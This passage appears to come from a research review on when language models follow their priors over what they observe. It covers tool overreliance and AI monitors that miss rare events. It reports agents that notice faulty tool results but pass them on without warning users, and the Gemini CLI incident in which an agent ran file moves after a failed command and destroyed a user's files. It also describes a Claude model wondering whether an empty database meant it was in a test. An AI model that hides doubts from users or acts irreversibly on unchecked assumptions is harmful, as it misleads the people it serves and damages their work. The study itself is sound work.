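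Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, replied by running the tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell and then rose again with model size, forming a U-shaped curve. Accuracy improved steadily on one task and still declined on four. The researchers then added one solved example to each prompt. The table gives accuracy on the three tasks, with parameter counts at the top.

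| Task | Solved example | 1 billion (%) | 8 billion (%) | 62 billion (%) | 540 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | No | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | Yes | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Resisting Correction | No | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | Yes | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Redefine | No | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | Yes | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

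With a solved example in the prompt, performance no longer declined all the way to the largest model on any of the four remaining tasks. The trend became U-shaped or flat, though medium-sized models could still do worse than the smallest. The main experiment drew a random example for each question. When every question used the same example, performance on one of the four tasks declined with model size again.

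Jason Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer, such as completing a famous saying. In this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easy task, and large ones recognise what the prompt requires. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. McKenzie and colleagues found it plausible for several other tasks but thought the strong-prior tasks were harder to predict, because further training on text might either teach a model when to follow the prompt or strengthen its priors.

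Performance can also follow a U shape without fully recovering. Without a solved example, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on all three tasks in the table. The smallest was trained on only 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference between them.

### Larger models follow reversed labels better

Another experiment, reported in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), seemed to point the other way. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with the labels swapped, so that a glowing film review was "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then had them label new examples. With two possible labels, a model that always followed the swap would score 0% against the normal labels, and one that ignored it would keep its usual score.

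When the labels were reversed, small models hardly changed their answers. Large models often followed the reversed labels, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM gives the clearest comparison between sizes, because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. Its accuracy fell as low as 31%, so it followed the reversed labels on 69% of questions.

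Instruction tuning removed this ability. No tuned version of PaLM followed the reversed labels more often than chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, although that training contained no reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that in small models, examples in the prompt cannot override the ordinary meaning of a label.

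The results from Memo Trap and the reversed labels are compatible. Memo Trap gives the model one instruction that competes with a well-known saying, while the reversed-label test gives it 32 examples that all contradict the labels' usual meaning. A larger model may have a stronger prior and also learn more from each example. Whether it follows the prior or the prompt would then depend on how much evidence the prompt contains.

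### Three measures that can disagree

Claims about model size are confusing partly because researchers measure different things. The total error rate counts every wrong answer. The share of errors that follow the prior describes which mistakes a model makes. The most direct measure of prior override is how often a model follows the observation when it conflicts with the prior, but this rate also falls when the model cannot read the observation.

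Suppose three models each answer questions about 900 ordinary pictures and 100 pictures that contradict what is usual. The usual answer is correct for an ordinary picture, so a wrong answer can't come from following the prior.

| Result | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 ordinary pictures | 180 | 18 | 18 |
| Correct on 100 unusual pictures | 40 | 30 | 60 |
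| Usual answer on unusual pictures | 30 | 65 | 38 |
| Other wrong answer on unusual pictures | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Total error rate | 24.0% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Share of errors that follow the prior | 12.5% | 74% | 66% |
| Chance of following the observation | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Both larger models make far fewer errors than the small one, and in both, a much larger share of the errors follows the prior. Model A is worse than the small model at following the observation, but model B is better. Model B's share rises mainly because it makes only 20 other mistakes, compared with the small model's 210. It also gives the usual answer to slightly more of the unusual pictures (38 against 30).

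### Comparing sizes within a family

Comparing a small model from one company with a large one from another cannot isolate the effect of size, because their data and training also differ. For example, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that the GPT and Claude families kept their remembered answers more often than Gemini, which was closer to the open models. Models within one family make a better comparison, though even they often differ in more than size.

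The broadest comparison of model sizes on images measures only total errors. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models from four families on about 29,000 questions each. The largest model in a family was usually the best or close to it. The paper also compared every pair within a family on each type of question, and the smaller model did better by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. In one, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% on jigsaw puzzles and a version with 30 billion scored 60%. The 30-billion version uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so which model is larger depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those used per token.

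Some of the 375 cases probably arose by chance, since only 133 passed a standard significance test, even before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. The study shows that size does not help with everything, but it provides little evidence about prior override because few of its questions used a picture that conflicted with a prior.

Vo and colleagues measured how often models gave the usual answer on VLMBias. Pixtral Large gave it 72.31% of the time and the smaller Pixtral 12B 58.96%, and larger open models in general were not consistently more accurate. They suggest that more knowledge leads to more bias. But if accuracy is the same and usual answers increase, the larger model is giving the usual answer in place of other wrong answers, and it may follow the picture just as often as the smaller one.

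*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) offers a more direct test with UML diagrams, which software engineers use to show how the parts of a program relate. It reverses the expected relations in the diagrams and compares models with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. The effect of size depended on both the model family and the test. On one set of diagrams, larger Qwen3 models did better, but larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On another, most of the larger open models did worse than the versions with 2 billion parameters.

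For text, *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a false sentence raised a model's score for the false answer. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the increase shrank from 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). If the scores of all other words stay the same, an increase of 9.69 multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 16,000, and an increase of 2.30 multiplies them by about 10. The Pythia family showed the same trend.

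Larger models in both families were also more easily influenced by irrelevant words. When the prompt began with a random word such as "Calculator", the increase in that word's score grew from 0.82 to 1.97 across the Cerebras-GPT models. A general decline in the influence of context therefore cannot explain why larger models resist false sentences more. Kukreja and colleagues measured scores, not final answers, and used models without instruction tuning.

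Xu and colleagues' distillation experiment shows no clear trend with model size. On one set of papers, distillation cut accuracy on edited documents by 3.4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 5.3 points for one with 4 billion. On a second set, the smaller model lost 4.5 points and the larger one lost 2.6.

Of the Claude models that Zhang and Li tested, the smaller Haiku had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but it was from an older generation than the others, so size may not be the reason.

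### Does reasoning before answering help?

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning avoids many of these problems, because the weights stay the same. Jason Wei and colleagues gave models a solved example, either with only the answer or with the reasoning as well. Including the reasoning raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.5% on Memo Trap and from 65.3% to 71.4% on Redefine. Its accuracy on Resisting Correction stayed at about 98%.

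The smallest PaLM model fell from 55.1% to 4.5% on Memo Trap when it had to reason before answering. It was too weak to reason well, and the scoring had also changed. Without reasoning, the test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two given answers, so a guess was right half the time. With reasoning, the model had to write the answer itself, and any answer that did not exactly match the correct one was marked wrong.

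Reasoning has helped less with images, raising accuracy on CounterCount's edited pictures by only 3.8 points, perhaps because reasoning in words cannot recover a part that the model failed to count. The results for agents are more encouraging. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the planted solutions they came across, and removing written reasoning made agents invent more answers after a tool failed. But Saxena and colleagues cite work by Gema and colleagues (2025), who built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

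A model can also note a conflict in its reasoning without changing its answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Gemini and two open models noted the conflict between document and memory much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude noted it more often in the explanation. In every model, pointing out the conflict was correlated with keeping the remembered answer, so a model that notices a contradiction may be more likely to reject the document than to follow it.

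## When do models trust their inputs too much?

Models often accept a wrong input even when they could have answered correctly without it. In a 2026 test of 14 models, altered web search results led agents to a false answer in 56% of runs on questions they could answer on their own. Trusting a tool is usually sensible, so the error is clearest when the result looks wrong, or when an agent doubts the result but passes it on without a warning.

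### False results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tampered with the results of three tools:

- Web search, for 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer.
- A sub-agent, meaning a second model that summarised documents for the first. Each altered summary replaced one main claim with a false one.
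- A code executor, for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed every number in the output by up to a factor of two and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the agent put the false content in its final answer after receiving it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate comes closer to measuring tool overreliance, which means accepting a wrong tool result that the model had the knowledge or means to reject.

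| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also answered 90 of the search questions. They adopted the false answer 49 to 59% of the time, and 33 to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

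The search test was severe because the researchers altered the results of every search. An agent that searched again found more support for the same false answer. A person using that search engine might well have believed that answer too.

An agent can do worse with a bad tool than with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with normal search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong paragraphs. A single early error did less damage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when the first search returned misleading results and later ones worked, close to its 44.8 with normal results throughout.

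### When should a tool win a disagreement?

Suppose a model and a tool both answer a yes-or-no question. The model is right with probability *p*, the tool is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

chance that the tool is right = *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

When a model and its tool disagree, the tool is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than the model. Take 1,000 questions and a model that is right 90% of the time. If the tool is right 99% of the time, they disagree on 108 questions, and the tool is right on 99 of those, or about 92%. If the tool is right 80% of the time, they disagree on 260 questions, and the tool is right on 80 of those, or about 31%.

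The percentages depend on independence, but the threshold does not, because the tool alone is right more often than the model alone whenever *r* is larger than *p*. On questions with more than two possible answers, the model and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives a similar threshold for deciding when to consult an outside source, which rises with the model's ability.

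By this rule, trusting a code executor is a good default. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93% of the arithmetic problems without one. If a working executor is right 99.9% of the time, it should be right in about 99% of the cases where the two disagree. The executor in the experiment was always wrong, but the agents had no evidence of this in advance.

However, the result itself can be a reason for doubt. Agents adopted 56% of the altered results that kept the correct sign and 15% of those that reversed it. In a harsher version of the test, which changed every number by a factor of at least two and sometimes about 100, agents still adopted 24.5% of the results.

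The values of *p* and *r* should also be specific to the question. Agents adopted false results for 57% of logarithms but only 13% of additions, which makes sense because logarithms are harder to work out or check without a tool.

A high rate of agreement with a tool is weak evidence of overreliance. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had small Qwen2.5 agents sort scientific papers by subject with the help of a trained predictor. The agent with 7 billion parameters gave the predictor's answer about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the one with 1.5 billion. Wang and Vemuri call the larger agent a parrot. But the predictor was right on 30%, 44% and 71% of papers in the three groups they tested, while the agent alone was right on 16%, 20% and 42%, so it did better by copying than by relying on its own answer. Its mistake was to stop after one tool call in 83% of cases,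 without checking a separate score meant to flag doubtful predictions.

### Doubts that agents do not pass on

Agents rarely tell the user that a tool result may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content came with a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer-30B, wrote most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

Agents that accepted a false tool result had often noticed a problem. Most models ran the code tool more often when its results were wrong. When two Qwen3 models with full reasoning traces adopted a false result from this tool, their final reasoning mentioned a problem in 88 to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73%. One of these two models never warned the user, and the other did so 7% of the time.

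The count of problems includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so it may overstate how often the models flagged the value itself as doubtful. The cases where a model wrote down the correct value and then reported the wrong one are harder to dismiss.

GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning. The two GPT models' summaries mentioned a problem in 4 to 15% of cases, but summaries may leave out doubts, so these figures are not comparable with Qwen's.

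### Faults with and without an error message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice a fault that produces no error message. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel-booking services and similar settings. In most runs, one tool call timed out, reported that the tool was unavailable, rejected a valid parameter, or returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item. Another model then judged from the agent's response whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

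Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked. Wrong values therefore raised the rate by only 32 points over working calls. The rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of one another, which suggests that agents respond mainly to the error message. This fits the earlier finding that agents invent answers more often when a failed call looks successful.

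Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to spot, since a price that is 20% too high can still look normal. The measure also misses any agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it.

Extended reasoning did not help the agents notice problems. Kraishan compared reasoning models with versions from the same families that answer without extended reasoning. The reasoning models noticed problems 9 points less often and changed their next action 10 points more often, and they were no more likely to complete the task as they would have without the fault. The comparison covered only three pairs, all older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

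### Visual tools and ToolGate

A tool's output can also lead a model to reject something it has seen correctly. In *ToolGate* (2026), Liu, Song and colleagues studied an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model, with tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. They asked for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time.

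The researchers then had a vision-language model check a sample of the tool results against the images. It found 309 cases in which the tool was wrong and the agent had been right before the call. In 43 of them (13.9%), the agent's answer then became wrong.

That figure is rough, because two runs of the automatic check disagreed in 35% of cases about whether a result was verifiable or correct. It also lacks a good baseline. Across all calls, whether or not the tool made a mistake, at least 11% of answers that were right before the call became wrong after it, so some of the 43 changes may be unrelated to the tool's error.

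A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues showed the model pictures of objects, along with a message from a supposed object detector. The model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible when the message confirmed it, but only 14% when the message wrongly reported no such object. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the 14% only to 46%.

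The remedy, also called ToolGate, is a small classifier that reads the transcript and decides whether each proposed tool call should run. It cut calls from 2.7 to about 1 per task and the amount of text processed by about a third. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.2% when the classifier was trained on other datasets, and to 72.5% when it was trained on the same ones. ToolGate mainly saves money. It decides before the tool runs, so it cannot recognise a wrong result.

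### Interventions that failed or had a cost

Telling agents to be careful helps a little. Yang and colleagues told six models to run a different check whenever a result conflicted with what they knew. Adoption of false results fell from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Telling the models to compare each search result with their own knowledge cut adoption to 68%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94% to 91% when the results were correct. Labelling the false search results "low reliability" cut adoption only to 70%.

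A more general reminder did not help in Kraishan's tests. The two models tested detected 59.6% of wrong values when instructed to check after every call whether the result was as expected, compared with 60.6% without that instruction.

Training was less successful still. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on search tasks in several ways:

- Training on examples of successful answers lowered accuracy with correct search results in all three models, even when the examples included resisting false ones.
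- Training the models to prefer responses that resisted false results reduced adoption by at most 4.7 points.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers increased adoption in two of the three models.

The models' internal activity differed clearly between correct and false results from the code executor, even when the agent accepted both. Steering that activity made the agent accept false results less often, but the strongest setting also cut one Qwen3 model's accuracy from 100% to 10% when the executor's results were correct.

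A model could resist wrong tool results by ignoring every tool, so resistance alone is a poor goal. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) therefore records whether the model's own answer was right as well as whether the tool's was. Four small open models kept a correct answer only 6.5 to 17.1% of the time when the tool was wrong, and replaced a wrong answer with a correct tool result 86 to 93% of the time. Fine-tuning helped Llama and Gemma models keep correct answers more often without making them less likely to accept correct tool results. It raised a Mistral model's rate of keeping correct answers by 42 percentage points, but lowered its rate of accepting correct tool results by 28.

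### How the same models make both errors

Claude Sonnet 5 failed to follow reversed data in 48% of its runs in Zhang and Li's biology tests, yet it adopted false search results 59% of the time. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes both errors in tool-assisted mathematics, where models sometimes trust wrong results and sometimes ignore correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a correct result when it reported 491 instead of the tool's 492. Which error a model makes must therefore depend partly on the situation.

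One likely factor is the strength of the prior. When Zhang and Li removed the prior by replacing gene names with codes, their agents became much more likely to follow the data. In Yang and colleagues' search test, adoption was 60% for facts that never change and 77% for facts that change quickly. Among questions the models could already answer, the rates were 54% and 56%, so the larger gap probably reflects what the models knew. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tools helped when a model had little confidence in the correct answer and hurt when it had a lot. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because tools can't improve an answer that is already right.

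Agents are also more likely to trust a false input when it is plausible. In experiments, they adopted 68% of false search answers that named something real and easily confused with the correct answer, 37% of those that were invented names or absurd numbers, and 13% of those taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the German chancellor. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may believe a tool when it supports one answer but not when it supports another, and that a false report is most dangerous when it matches a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

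The evidence on format is less clear. Models that reject a bare false sentence often follow a fluent passage, but the passage also supplies more apparent evidence. False arithmetic results misled agents 40% of the time when they came from the code executor and 2% when they came from the user. However, the prompt for the executor also told the agent to use it, so the comparison changed more than the format. In a closer comparison, Varlamov and colleagues presented the same false value as a tool result or as a retrieved passage. Two of five models repeated the value less often when it appeared in a passage, by 11 and 35 points, and the other three showed no clear difference.

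The least tested explanation is that a model's trust in its inputs depends on whether the task invites doubt. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide how far to rely on an imperfect partner, and it made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios. The same model followed reversed data in only 65% of Zhang and Li's runs, where the question didn't raise the issue of trust. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, and adding warnings to prompts has had mixed effects. A direct test would give one model the same true and false tool results in two versions of a task, one that asks only for the answer and one that also asks whether the tool can be trusted.

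## What can an agent miss in an environment it monitors?

An agent that watches for rare events can miss many of them and still be right almost all the time. The clearest evidence that priors cause such misses comes from medical imaging, where 25 models in a 2025 test averaged 71% accuracy on ordinary anatomy and 28% on rare variants. Agents that diagnose cloud failures or sort security alerts also misread or overlook evidence, but lack of skill may explain many of those errors. Nearly all these results come from laboratory tests on recorded data, so they cannot show how often deployed monitors fail this way.

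### Why high accuracy can hide the misses

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 readings, 10 of which are anomalies. An agent that always reports "normal" is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the anomalies. An agent that handles every normal reading correctly but has a 30% chance of overriding each anomaly misses three on average. It is about 99.97% accurate, yet has only about a 3% chance of catching all ten.

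Some suspicion of odd readings is rational. If an agent monitored about 10,000 normal readings and 10 real anomalies, wrongly flagging just 1% of the normal readings would produce about 100 false alarms. A monitor therefore needs separate scores for the anomalies it catches and the false alarms it avoids.

### Security alerts

*CORTEX* (2025) reports that security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites some studies that put the share of false alarms close to 99%, and industry reports that put it at 40 to 45%. If 99% of alerts are false, an agent could dismiss every one and be 99% accurate.

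*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a case in which high accuracy hid a missed attack. On 35 alerts, five of which were attacks, GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 88.6% accurate. Both found four of the five attacks, and the difference in accuracy came entirely from false alarms. Five attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to nearly 100%. On a second set of 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, GPT-5 found 96% of the attacks and Claude found all of them.

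*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, scores agents separately on detecting attacks and rejecting false alarms. It gives more weight to detection, because a missed attack leaves the intruder inside the system, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. It puts experienced human analysts at about 85 to 90% on detection and 70 to 80% on rejecting false alarms.

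These scores don't show why an agent missed an attack. It may have expected a false alarm, failed to find the relevant log or misunderstood what it found. A counterfactual test could separate these causes by adding traces of an attack to the logs behind a routine alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a suitable setting, in which agents search a live log system filled with replayed activity and the true labels stay hidden.

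### Medical images and road scenes

Most of the vision-model tests described earlier used edited or generated pictures. For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) used real scans and photographs of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one. They paired 100 of these images with 100 ordinary ones and asked simple questions about what each showed. The table gives results for three leading models of the time and the average for three medical students.

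| Reader | Correct, ordinary anatomy (%) | Correct, rare anatomy (%) | Usual answer, rare anatomy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |

Between 83 and 93% of these three models' errors on rare anatomy matched the answer for typical anatomy. When the kidneys were fused, the tested models reported two separate ones in 96% of cases. Horseshoe kidney, the main form of this condition, affects about one person in 500, so a program that always answered "two" would rarely be wrong in an ordinary clinic. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models did so on only 2.5% of the rare images.

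A model could answer questions about ordinary anatomy from memory, so the scores on those questions do not prove that the models can read the scans. To distinguish reading from recall, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices, then asked whether one organ was above, below, left or right of another. In the prompt, they told the models to rely on the image and not on anatomy.

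In a test of four models, all now old, GPT-4o's answers to left/right questions matched the image 50.6% of the time, which is chance, and matched standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. With a letter marked on each organ, GPT-4o scored about 60% when the question gave both names and letters, and over 85% when it gave only letters. The model could compare positions, so the names seem to have caused most of the errors. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro did poorly even with markers on a blank white background, which suggests they lacked that ability.

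Evidence from chest X-rays is harder to interpret. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 X-rays and found that they over-reported common findings and missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs. A prior based on frequency would produce this pattern, but the rare findings may also be harder to see. The two miss rates are also based on only 18 X-rays with a fracture and 21 with a collapsed lung. Most of the models also invented findings on normal X-rays, so a monitor's prior does not always favour "normal".

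A model trained on reports of mostly normal scans may learn to ignore the scans. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) argues that a model can learn to write sentences about normal anatomy from language alone but needs the scan to describe disease. Training only on the abnormal findings raised the model's F1 score from 0.304 to 0.427. This improvement is consistent with the argument but does not show that the model had been ignoring the scans.

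*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on recorded road scenes. The models relied heavily on language priors, reacted little to changes in the weather, and made confident driving decisions even without an image. None of them was driving a car. Ignoring a change in the weather is also an error only when the change should affect the decision.

### Do several readers catch more?

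Adding readers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent readers each miss 30% of anomalies, all three miss a given anomaly 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Three copies of one model share their weights and priors, so all three may miss the same anomalies, nearly 30% of the total. Their agreement would then look like confirmation that nothing was wrong. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, as runs of o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 did on VLMBias.

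Different models can also share errors. Wang and Li measured the correlation between models' errors with the coefficient φ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Across pairs of models it ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and averaged 0.46. If two readers each miss a share *m* of anomalies, then

share that both miss = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 30% and φ at 0.46, both readers miss the same anomaly about 19% of the time, twice the 9% expected if they were independent. The X-ray figure is only a rough guide to missed anomalies, because it also counts invented findings. Part of the correlation probably also comes from the questions. Five of the six models made an error more than 96% of the time when asked for a possible diagnosis, so they would often have been wrong together whatever their priors.

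The rule for combining answers also matters. Combining all six models cut invented findings by up to 84.8% but increased missed ones. A majority vote discards a finding that only one model reports, whether that model invented it or was the only one to see it. Raising an alarm whenever any model reports a problem would catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. In the example of 10,000 readings, three independent models that each wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings would raise about 297 false alarms, compared with 100 for a single model.

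### Cloud failures

When an online service breaks down, an agent can search the service's performance measurements and logs for the component that failed first. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on OpenRCA, a set of 335 recorded incidents with known causes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a fully correct diagnosis in 12.5% of cases.

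Kim and colleagues used another model to look for mistakes in all 1,675 runs and checked its classifications themselves. Agents misinterpreted data in 71.2% of runs and left relevant data unexamined in 63.9%. When a prompt required a hypothesis for each type of measurement, Claude Sonnet 4 examined more of the data but misinterpreted it about as often. The researchers did not test whether the misinterpretations matched what the models already expected, so the 71.2% figure doesn't measure how often priors overrode observation.

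Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, extracted the abnormal readings in advance and gave them to an agent based on GPT-5.2. The faulty component had abnormal readings in 69 of 70 cases, but the agent gave a fully correct answer in only 12. Missing data therefore cannot explain most of the failures, although the evidence was often hard to pick out. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) found that the true cause was among the candidates in 99% of incident windows but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. Many of the other large scores came from routine fluctuations, so an agent needs a good prior about what is normal for the system it monitors.

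Gopal and Krishnan's other results also suggest that the agent lacked specialist knowledge. Rules drawn from its earlier failures raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9% on a separate set of 78 cases. One misleading expectation came from the prompt rather than from training. Removing the instruction to prefer the component that misbehaved earliest raised the share to 24.4%.

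An agent can also name the right cause without enough evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 did so in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. It may have made a sound inference from partial evidence, or it may have guessed a common fault. Such a guess would be wrong when the fault was unusual. The invented causes in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) are a different problem, because the incident reports often contained too little information to identify the real cause.

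The OpenRCA agents were told from the start that something had failed, so their results give little evidence of how often an agent would report that a failing system was healthy.

### Errors in the agent's own records

A single misreading can affect everything an agent does afterwards. Imagine an agent that makes a backup every night:

1. The copy command returns "0 files copied", but the agent expects success and takes the backup as done.
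2. It deletes an older backup to free space.
3. It writes "backup completed" in its log.
4. After three such nights, the storage system warns that the backups are missing. The agent reads its log, finds three completed backups and dismisses the warning.

Bayes' rule shows how much the log can distort the agent's estimate. Suppose the odds that the backups work start at 99:1, and the warning is 1,000 times more likely if they don't. The warning alone cuts the odds to 99:1,000, a 9% probability that the backups work. But if the agent treats each log entry as ten times more likely when the backups work, three entries multiply the odds by 1,000 and bring the probability back to 99%. The entries should not have changed the odds, since the agent would have written them whether or not the backups worked.

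This goes beyond belief inertia because a new copy of the agent, or a better model, can adopt the mistake from the log. Gemini's false notes about Pokémon had a similar effect.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning failures in six open models diagnosing cloud incidents. GPT-5 labelled 3,073 runs for 16 kinds of failure, including treating an assumed tool result as fact. Runs in which the model fixed on one explanation too early, or kept a claim after contrary evidence, were at least 15 percentage points less likely to reach a correct diagnosis. However, harder incidents might cause both the reasoning failures and the wrong answers. Riddell and colleagues consider it plausible that early errors compound, but they did not test this directly.

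Errors can also pass between agents. In the system that Kim and colleagues studied, one agent planned the investigation and another ran the code, returning only a written summary. In 3.4% of the steps they analysed, the planner misunderstood what the results represented. The planner could not see the code, so it could not detect when the code departed from its instructions.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

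A reported incident from July 2025 seems to follow the same course. Gemini CLI is a Google coding assistant that runs commands on a user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* summarises what the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported, and a news report in the AI Incident Database adds detail. Together they give this sequence:

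1. Gupta asked Gemini to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder.
2. Gemini correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran the command to create the folder, but the command failed.
4. It carried on as if the folder existed and ran a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files.

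The move command may have overwritten the files because the destination folder did not exist. When the folder is missing, the command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file then replaces the one before it, and only the last survives.

The account rests on limited evidence. The AI Incident Database's editor traces it to Gupta's own bug report and a purported log of the session. A reader of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, posted by anuraag2601, quoted Gemini's explanation that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that Gemini had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful. Gemini also wrote that the files were in "an unknown location", whereas the database describes them as overwritten. Gemini was evidently reconstructing what had happened, so its explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

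This was prior override if the first command returned an error, because Gemini then followed its expectation against a clear observation. If the command failed silently, Gemini had no contrary observation yet, and the case is closer to the failed tool calls that looked successful. In both cases, the later commands relied on a folder that Gemini had not confirmed existed, and listing the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the mistake.

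### An empty database taken for a test

An agent can also notice an anomaly and then explain it away. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a database that nobody had set up. It wrote that the database was "essentially empty", then considered whether it was in "a test scenario" where it should run a command pointing to the real one. Anthropic found that one class of internal features linked to awareness of being tested was active, for genuine reasons, in about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. In some of these, Claude was stuck and had come to believe that the task was impossible or the environment was broken. In another example, it had to prove a theorem it believed was false and wondered whether the real task was to notice that.

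Claude described the database's contents correctly, so it did not override that observation. Its guess was also reasonable, because Claude was in an artificial environment and the database was broken. Anthropic does not report that Claude dismissed a real fault because of this guess.

The same guess could be a serious mistake in a deployed monitor. Suppose 95 of every 100 empty databases a model meets in training are part of a test, but only 5 of every 100 it meets at a company are. The other 95 at the company might come from a failed connection or an accidental deletion. A model that kept its expectation from training would initially put the odds at 19:1 in favour of a test, when they were actually 19:1 against. It could still mention that this might be a test without causing harm, as long as it also told someone the database was empty.

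## What makes models rely more on what they observe?

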